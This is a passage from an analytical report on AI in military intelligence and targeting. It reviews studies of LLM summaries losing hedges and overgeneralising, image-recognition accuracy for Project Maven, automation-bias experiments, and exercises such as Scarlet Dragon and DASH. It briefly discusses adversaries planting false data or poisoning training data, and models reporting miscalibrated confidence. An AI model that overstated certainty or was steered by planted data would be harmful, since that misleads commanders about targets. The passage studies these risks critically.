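Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all findings that reached the next clinician with the right level of certainty. That share was just under a quarter with the plain request and between 33% and 42% with the longer one.

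These numbers probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A summary is supposed to drop minor findings, and about a third of the marked items were flat denials such as "no pneumonia", where there was no doubt to lose. Software did the marking, and two of the researchers judged only 82% of the items in a sample correct. The study also didn't compare the models with human doctors, who may drop many hedges themselves. All three models are smaller or older than the best ones available in late 2026. Even so, marking errors can't easily explain why nearly all the distortion was towards certainty.

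In a further experiment, the researchers showed Gemini single phrases and asked how certain each one was. It chose the right level for 78% of 500 phrases. It recognised doubt much more often than it preserved it, so the problem seems to lie mainly in how it writes summaries. An intelligence agency might be able to have software list every hedge in a report before drafting the summary, then check the draft against the list. However, the model was weakest at telling "possible" from "probable", and Directive 203 depends on distinctions of about that size.

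Spoken language may lose even more when it is summarized. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) tested summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that they tended to lose conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I guess". Formal hedges sometimes became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. An intercepted phone call is almost entirely conversational. If a caller says "I dunno, rockets or something", a summary could turn this into "The caller mentioned rockets" and lose the only sign that he was guessing.

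One remedy is to record uncertainty as data instead of relying on wording to convey it. According to *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026), earlier systems for summarising posts about disasters typically treated all posts as equally certain once labelled. The proposed system gives each post separate scores for plausibility and confidence and keeps them until it writes the report. A reviewer could see these scores, though they could be wrong.

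### Broader claims than the source made

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It checked whether the summaries changed results from the past tense to the present, turned descriptions into recommendations, or dropped quantities, so that a finding about some patients became a finding about patients in general. In an intelligence summary, the same changes would turn "twelve crates entered the shed" into "crates enter the shed", and perhaps into "the shed should be a target".

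ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This study is stronger than the hospital test in one respect, because the comparison shows that people can do the task better.

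Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies led to more broad conclusions in its summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The summaries contained 65 after a simple request and 80 after the request to avoid inaccuracies. A longer instruction helped in the hospital test, perhaps because it named the specific mistake to avoid instead of asking for accuracy in general. This is only a guess, since the models and measures also differed, but a military office could test it cheaply.

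Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised, while those by LLaMA 3.3 were far more likely to overgeneralise. In Peters and Chin-Yee's March 2025 study, newer models tended to do worse. The hospital test of newer models measured whether summaries dropped expressions of doubt, not how broadly they generalised, so the two studies can't be combined to show a trend. The 2025 results don't show whether the Pentagon's summaries became broader when it switched from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, but they are a good reason to check.

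A broad conclusion such as "the drug works" may be reasonable if the drug worked in a large, careful trial. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. For an intelligence summary, the stricter standard seems right, because a commander who reads "the army stores rockets here" cannot tell that the claim is based on one delivery of crates.

### Long documents and conflicting sources

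Longer texts may make overgeneralisation worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts, and nearly seven times as high in summaries of full articles as in the articles. But they tested fewer models on the full articles, which were all clinical studies, so length may not be the main reason for the difference.

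In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the American research institute RAND tested LLM systems on a task closer to an analyst's job. The systems had to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separate partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones, for example, and allow for conflicting opinions. They were right 48% to 54% of the time, well above the 17% or so expected from guessing evenly among the categories. The task was harder than a simple choice between true and false. RAND calls the results preliminary.

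Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend adding claims that draw on several documents, so that a test can cover agreement and conflict between sources. The lack of such claims is a large gap for intelligence work. The mechanic and the second informant do not contradict each other, but a third might say that the crates held water pipes. A good summary would report that disagreement, while a poor one might include only the version that most passages support, even if all those passages go back to one person.

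Intelligence analysts also have to notice patterns over time, such as a truck that arrives every Tuesday. In *Testing Time* (2025), NSPDI, a University of Virginia institute, tested how well 13 models could recognise, distinguish and describe series of measurements over time. Models that handled only language did worst, and models that could also process images did best, though not perfectly. More time to reason often made the models' judgements less reliable, but reasoning models have changed a good deal since that October 2025 finding.

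Few tests described as military measure summarising. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, built a defence benchmark of 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones from public American doctrine and defence news. It tests whether a model can identify what a term means or why a navy held an exercise. A model could answer every question correctly and still drop the word "may" when summarising an informant's report. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less formal trial of Microsoft's Copilot, with impressions of its answers but no error rate.

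A closer test comes from cybersecurity. In one stage of *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), models draft threat intelligence reports and experts judge them. The summaries are meant to be "significantly richer and more actionable" than their sources. That standard could reward useful context, but also additions that the sources don't support, so it would need to be paired with a strict check for faithfulness to the sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on analysing public information, concludes that there has been far more demonstration than evaluation. Standard benchmarks and assessments by human analysts are still largely absent.

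### When a model states its own confidence

An LLM can also attach its own confidence level, which is easy to confuse with how certain the source is. A model might give 95% confidence that it has copied a sentence correctly, even if the sentence reports a rumour about rockets. A brief that reads "confidence: 95%" would then mislead anyone who took the number as the likelihood that the rumour was true.

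The models' own confidence estimates have not been very reliable either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. Another study in the review found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty.

The models' use of probability terms is also a problem. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean probability of about 68% for GPT-4o's "almost certain" on a set of science questions, which falls in Directive 203's range for "likely". The phrase "pretty sure" has a mean of 100%, although most people would probably consider it the weaker phrase. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors may use these words differently. But an agency can't assume that an LLM's "almost certain" means 95% to 99% just because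 the directive defines it that way. It would be safer to have the software copy the analysts' own terms and never supply new ones.

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so developers often have one LLM grade another's. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies found this to be the best automatic method, but at least one found almost no agreement between several LLM graders and human judges. Older automatic measures may miss the problem entirely. In the hospital test, a standard measure of similarity in meaning gave scores of around 82% in every condition, including those where the models had removed the doubt from two in five findings.

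### What is known about image recognition

The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven's image recognition come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later summarised. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures describe software from 2024 or earlier and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of the system that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

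No newer official rate appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. Its director mentioned continuous work to improve accuracy, according to ExecutiveGov, but the results that Breaking Defense (2025) reported from his conference announcement in May 2025 were about speed. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, he said that the agency had accredited two imagery models against formal criteria and had created a standard "model card", a document that describes a model and usually its test results. The agency has therefore probably measured error rates for at least those two models.

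Shelby Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the agency, calls computer vision mature in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) and blames institutions for using it too little. She makes her strongest case for using it to detect changes across wide areas and follow objects over time. Software is well suited to these tasks because a person can't compare thousands of pictures every day, and a machine only has to point out where to look.

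Her argument is weaker for identifying targets, as she partly acknowledges. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but a targeteer may need to know which of two similar Russian tanks it is, a T-72 or a T-90. Telling them apart takes many labelled examples of each, which go out of date when an enemy modifies its equipment. Her claim is compatible with the 2024 figures, since software can be good at detecting that something has moved and much worse at identifying it.

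Bad training data can also make software confident and wrong. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. The general responsible blamed the training data. Showing only detections scored above 0.8 would still have left many of the system's mistakes on an analyst's display.

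### One thousand launchers among 100,000 vehicles

A single accuracy figure also does not show how many false alarms a reviewer will see. Suppose satellites photograph 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are rocket launchers. If a detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, reviewers will receive 900 correct flags and 4,950 false alarms.

It will flag 900 real launchers and 5% of the other 99,000 vehicles, which is 4,950 false alarms. The analysts therefore receive 5,850 flagged vehicles, of which 900 are launchers, a precision of about 15%.

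Yet the detector classified 94,950 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99%, because only 1% of the vehicles are launchers. The Pentagon's 60% is also ambiguous. It could, for example, be the share of objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were correct.

The detector is still useful because it saves time. At 30 seconds a picture, analysts would need about 833 hours to check all 100,000 vehicles, but only 49 to check the flagged ones. It becomes dangerous only if people treat a flag as confirmation that a vehicle is a launcher. Analysts could also check the flagged vehicles with a second sensor, such as radar. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 810 launchers and about 250 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 77%. But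 the two steps together would miss 190 launchers. The sensors might well make some of the same mistakes, too, because a lorry carrying long pipes could fool both.

Even a correct label can lead to the wrong target. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that people watching had missed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the ground commander then called in a strike. The three men inside had been working at an olive press. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The American military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. As a test of image recognition, the detection was a success because there was a vehicle, but the software had no way to establish who was in it.

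Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which seems a fair description of the public record. His title also mentions a rise in civilian deaths, but that is weaker evidence against the software, since deaths can also rise because forces carry out more strikes or follow looser rules.

### Planted data

An enemy that knows software is analyzing its signals has a reason to send false ones. It can hide real launchers, put out decoys, stage radio traffic or spread false reports through informants and public websites. If it can get false material into a model's training data, it may affect the model itself. Directive 203 already lists deception among the things that analysts must consider about a source.

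Tests of whether an LLM's summary is faithful to its sources can't detect planted material, because a faithful summary of a false report is itself false. Repeating a false story also helps the deceiver. If ten websites carry the same invented story about rockets, a retrieval system may return only those ten pages, and the LLM may describe the claim as widely reported. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but might notice that the ten stories appeared within an hour of one another.

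Camouflage already limits image recognition in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That figure doesn't apply to Maven, because his drones work at much closer range than a satellite, but camouflage is a problem for Maven too.

Dover's *The impact of large language models on intelligence* recommends recording where information came from at every stage and stress-testing assessments against poisoned data. These records would help with the ten websites, since they might show that all ten relied on a single original post, but they would help less against a trusted informant whom the enemy had turned.

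### Why classified data may give different results

It isn't clear whether LLMs would do better or worse on intelligence reports than on hospital notes. Analysts use a fixed set of likelihood terms, which software could learn to copy exactly, and a developer could adapt a model to the format. But raw reports contain code names, bad translations and lies. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Princeton student thesis, argues that intelligence work poses challenges that ordinary LLM use doesn't, beyond the higher stakes.

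Tests that use public material can overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the material in training. Park and colleagues kept their test passages out of their own model's training data, but they could not do that for other companies' models, and American doctrine has been on the internet for years. A classified report from last night would be new to any model. According to Pierson, secrecy regularly stops developers from getting the data they need to retrain image models as an enemy adapts, so a model that did well when it was accredited may already perform worse.

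Checking the answers is also harder in intelligence work than in medicine. A patient with possible pneumonia may have a scan the next day, which researchers can compare with the record, but an agency may never learn what was inside the crates in a shed. It can still measure whether a summary matches its sources, but often it will not find out whether the sources were right.

The public tests also examine one step at a time. CSIS notes that Palantir's documentation lists image detection and generative AI as separate capabilities of the Maven Smart System. Errors could arise when results pass from one to the other. For example, the image software might label an object "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.41. If the LLM receives only the label, its summary will mention a launcher but not the score, and testing either program alone would not reveal the problem. Pierson writes that there is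 still little doctrine on how to handle such scores.

Staff could test the whole process on old files by inserting doubtful detections and informant statements hedged with "may", then checking how the finished briefs describe them. With 1,000 such caveats, they could estimate the share that remains in the briefs to within about three percentage points, and they could publish that figure without releasing any of the reports.

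## Experiments on people who review machine advice

A test like that would stop at the finished brief, which someone then has to read and accept or reject. Researchers can measure this step too, by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most participants have been doctors or members of the public, and none of the experiments below tested serving targeteers on real target folders.

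### What counts as automation bias

Strictly, automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on the hypothetical compound because software labelled a load of water pipes as rockets. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale records risked an error of omission.

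People can follow a machine's advice without being biased. If a detector is right 95% of the time and an analyst working alone is right 80% of the time, the analyst will make fewer mistakes by always accepting the detector's output, even though each remaining mistake will look like blind trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore calls reliance appropriate only when people follow good advice and also reject bad advice. An experiment that reports only how often people accepted wrong advice leaves out how often they failed to follow good advice.

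Fatigue and loss of skill can cause similar mistakes. A tired reviewer also misses errors in reports written without machine help, and rest should help. An analyst who has let software label vehicles for two years may no longer be able to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and so would miss a wrong label even when checking carefully.

Anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person hears, is harder to separate from automation bias because the first answer often comes from the machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain a common way to measure this pull, called the weight of advice:

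weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, software suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the software's answer, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it completely. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is honest and independent, but people typically move only about 30% of the way. A large shift towards a machine's answer therefore does not prove bias by itself.

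### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They learned to look at features such as the shape of the tail and had five practice rounds with feedback. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

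After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the adviser was an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right, for a total of eight combinations. In a ninth group of rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

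Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners tend to distrust AI, people who know a little tend to trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more balanced.

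The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest and the top of the scale depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct identifications out of five, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

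Most participants in these experiments were not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do such a task, and there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. A later experiment with military cadets suggests that junior personnel do differ from the public.

### Cadets and other military samples

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the original survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice. Among rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 18.2%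 for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group's first answers were as accurate in the real rounds, the cadets abandoned roughly 11% of their correct answers after wrong advice, and the public roughly 35%.

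Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and infer that distrust of algorithms was more common than excessive trust. This inference is less convincing, because only about half the rounds had correct advice, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting nearly all of it. The figure probably includes rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer, and keeping a correct answer after the advice confirms it doesn't show distrust.

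The cadets had more background in AI than the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that education may have made them more careful. But in their statistical model, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who followed wrong advice, so the cause of the difference remains unclear. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and wrong answers had no consequences for either group. The design could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

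Other military experiments also suggest that people do not accept whatever a machine recommends. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a researcher describes an experiment in which people were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. In a simulation by the Australian Army Research Centre, participants did not always believe an AI tool's data. However, experimenters usually tell participants that the advice comes from a machine. A targeteer looking at a dot on Maven's map may just think of it as intelligence.

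### Professionals given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a recent test of LLM advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the protocol. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

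Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with the flawed set. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's average includes three cases with good advice. If they did as well on those as the first group, they were right in about 62% of the flawed cases. They had more than twelve minutes per case, far longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described, so haste alone doesn't explain the errors.

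The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, made that comparison. Correct advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

Experiments on image reading, which is closer to imagery analysts' work, have found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

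| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other tests have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and improvements were more common. But the model was wrong only 120 times, and in 12 of those cases a pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the model's mistakes, so a headquarters could accurately report the low overall rate and still have a problem with reviewers adopting the model's errors.

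Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later, with a time limit on half the images each time. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger. Time pressure increased reliance on machines in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others.

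Reviewers also make errors of omission, which get less attention. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which faulty computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified without help. An imagery analyst could similarly overlook a clinic that the software failed to mark.

### Explanations and confidence scores

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Designers can therefore try to reduce it, and many start by adding explanations to the machine's advice.

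For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced people's aversion to the system and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

Other experiments had less encouraging results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an LLM. Explanations made them rely more on the LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analysis written by an LLM did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did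 not remove the harm.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that may explain the difference. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task alone. In the experiment with 308 people, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. A link to the informant's report would let a reviewer check the claim that the shed is probably a depot, which a fluent paragraph defending the claim would not. Visible inconsistencies in the LLM's explanations also made people less likely to accept its wrong answers, so a drafting tool that hides contradictions may remove a useful warning.

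Designers can also have the machine present reasons to doubt its own recommendation. The assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives reasons for its answer when a user's trust is low and reasons for a different answer when trust is high. If a user has accepted the last fifty targets, a similar tool could present the best evidence that a small building in the next compound is a clinic.

Confidence scores are simpler to add, and people respond to them. The West Point cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The experiment chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues regard the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding sensibly to a claim that had no bearing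 on the adviser's accuracy. A false confidence score from a vendor could have the same effect.

An agency should therefore check the confidence scores against results before showing them to reviewers. Of 1,000 detections scored at 0.9, about 900 should be correct. The overconfident US Air Force targeting system from 2021 would have failed this check badly.

### Training, doctrine and two air-defence systems

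Some evidence supports training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that LLM support helps more when people are also trained in AI. But the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of such training and still did worse with flawed advice. There was no untrained group for comparison, so they might have done even worse without it.

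Skill at the underlying task may help more than knowledge of AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though it still misled them more than half the time. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study also relied less on the machine. If this carries over to intelligence work, an imagery analyst might benefit more from another month of studying imagery than from a course on how LLMs work.

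Through their rules and routines, organisations also teach people how much to rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire automatically while a person supervises, but the two services use them in very different ways.

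The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode because it was faster and ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Guidance from 2002 made it the default. But crews trained with rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Those two aircraft were a large share of Patriot's launches, which numbered only 11 according to Breaking Defense. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

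The Navy's doctrine and training for Aegis favour human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

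The comparison shows that doctrine can make people rely on similar machines to very different degrees, and that a preference for human judgement has its own dangers. It can't show which approach is safer, because the two systems face different threats and there were only a few incidents. It suggests that a headquarters should decide deliberately when staff may accept Maven's output rather than leave this to habit, because a long run of good results may lead staff to accept everything.

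### A second reviewer or a first answer

The Vincennes incident also suggests that adding a second reviewer may not prevent mistakes, since several people worked on the same track and still got it wrong. But it was one incident under extreme stress, not an experiment, and there is much less direct evidence on second reviewers than on explanations.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors. If their misses are independent, only about four errors will get past both. But if 15 of the errors are visible only in an old photograph that neither reviewer opens, a second reader of the same brief can at best reduce the misses from 20 to 15. The second reviewer would be more useful if they started from different evidence, such as a current map of schools and clinics.

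Reviewers can also give their own answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The other experiments loosely fit that finding. Radiologists who saw the machine's suggestions as they worked were 37 to 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right. Wrong advice did far less damage to the accuracy of the cadets and of the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study, who had all judged for themselves first. But the tasks were so different that answering first may not be the reason.

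These experiments also show the limits of judging before seeing the machine's answer, since both groups still gave up some correct answers. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Seeing the machine's answer first may do little harm when that answer is usually good.

At Minab, judging first could have meant showing a reviewer a recent picture without its database label and asking what the building was. This takes longer than approving a label, and it can't help with a site that software has left out, because the reviewer never receives its picture.

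### Planting known errors

A headquarters can test which of these remedies works for its own staff by planting errors in their workload and counting how many they catch. Airport security services similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

A team outside the review process would prepare false nominations that resemble real ones. One might have an outdated category code, and another a summary that drops the word "may". To test for errors of omission, the team could take a known school and remove the software's warning about it. Software would then mix these cases into the normal workload at random. The team would keep a list of them and block every one before it could reach a strike order. Because that block could fail, starting with old files in an exercise would be safer.

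Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 nominations a day, and ten of them are planted errors. Over 30 days, they will see 300 of these. If they reject 225, their catch rate is 75%, give or take about five percentage points. A reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%, so the team also needs a set of nominations that it has thoroughly verified as sound. Reviewers who reject 75% of the planted errors can tell them from sound nominations if they reject only 5% of the sound ones, but mostly can't if they reject 70%.

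The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers found 60 real errors that month and catch 75% of all errors, there were probably about 80, of which about 20 went unnoticed. But this assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The outdated Minab record survived several reviews, so the number missed could be higher.

The planted errors also have to be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Physicians who see an error in every second case may become suspicious, while a reviewer who has just seen 99 sound nominations probably won't. A short test that staff know about could therefore make review look better than it usually is. Planting errors continuously may sustain the extra vigilance, which would be a benefit.

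The same method could measure how review time affects accuracy. The team could randomly give reviewers two minutes for some planted cases and twenty for others, then compare the catch rates. If reviewers caught 75% of the errors with twenty minutes and 40% with two, they would miss 60 of every 100 errors at the faster pace instead of 25.

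## What exercises and wargames show about speed and escalation

The US Army and Air Force have timed staff who work with AI, but they don't seem to have published how many planted errors those staff catch. The available results come from live exercises, simulations and LLM wargames. Live exercises measure what a headquarters can do with real soldiers and networks, and simulations compare the plans that people and software produce for the same problem. Both provide evidence about speed. In LLM wargames, models play the leaders of states in a crisis and researchers record how far the models escalate, so the results are mostly evidence about LLMs.

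### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted claim about speed is that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, the US Army XVIII Airborne Corps's series of exercises. CSET's case study *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps used the exercises to develop Maven with several software companies. In the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*, an Air Force sergeant explains that in one exercise the Army's software finds the targets, his team passes the information on, and aircraft strike. According to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023), officials see the result as a template that other units can copy, not as a weapon system.

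Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports CSET's comparison with the 2003 cell, which was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that 20 soldiers managed the same workload.

Matching the 2003 cell's workload in an exercise may not mean doing the same job. The 2003 cell worked against an enemy that hid and moved among civilians, and the cell's mistakes killed people. An exercise takes place in a training area, where no military building has been converted to civilian use. The comparison also measures output, so it counts wrong approvals the same as right ones. The organisers of an exercise know what every target really is and could easily count the errors, so this is a missed opportunity.

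It is also unclear whom the figure of 20 should include. Maven depends on imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and on company engineers, and the 2003 cell may have done some of that work itself. If 300 people elsewhere supported the corps' team, counting them would lower the ratio from 100 to one to about six to one. Ordinary computing also improved greatly in the two decades between the war and the exercises. The corps could isolate Maven's contribution by giving half its teams Maven and half older tools, then setting them all the same problems.

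The claim may still be true, since a shared screen could plausibly save a lot of staff, but it isn't evidence that 20 people checked targets as carefully as 2,000 had. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a team of 20 could spend an average of 72 seconds of one person's time on each.

An exercise in December 2025 concentrated instead on drones, defences against drones and the rapid sharing of targeting data through Maven, according to *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025).

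### Attack plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, military operators spent two weeks with developers from industry and the Air Force, who built small programs to speed up decisions in a fast-moving battle.

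DASH 2 compared human-only teams with software-assisted teams at matching weapons to targets. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the Air Force's battle-management office led the experiment, with partners that included a human-performance research unit. DASH 3 required fuller plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of aircraft. The DASH 2 figures below come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and the DASH 3 figures come from the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

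| Measure | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time taken | 16 minutes | about 8 seconds |
| DASH 2: plans produced | 3 | 10 |
| DASH 3: time taken | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: share judged workable | 48% | 97% (best system) |

In DASH 2, people needed 320 seconds per plan and the software needed 0.8 seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a claim that the algorithms were about 400 times faster, probably based on these times. But some of the plans the software produced would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future.

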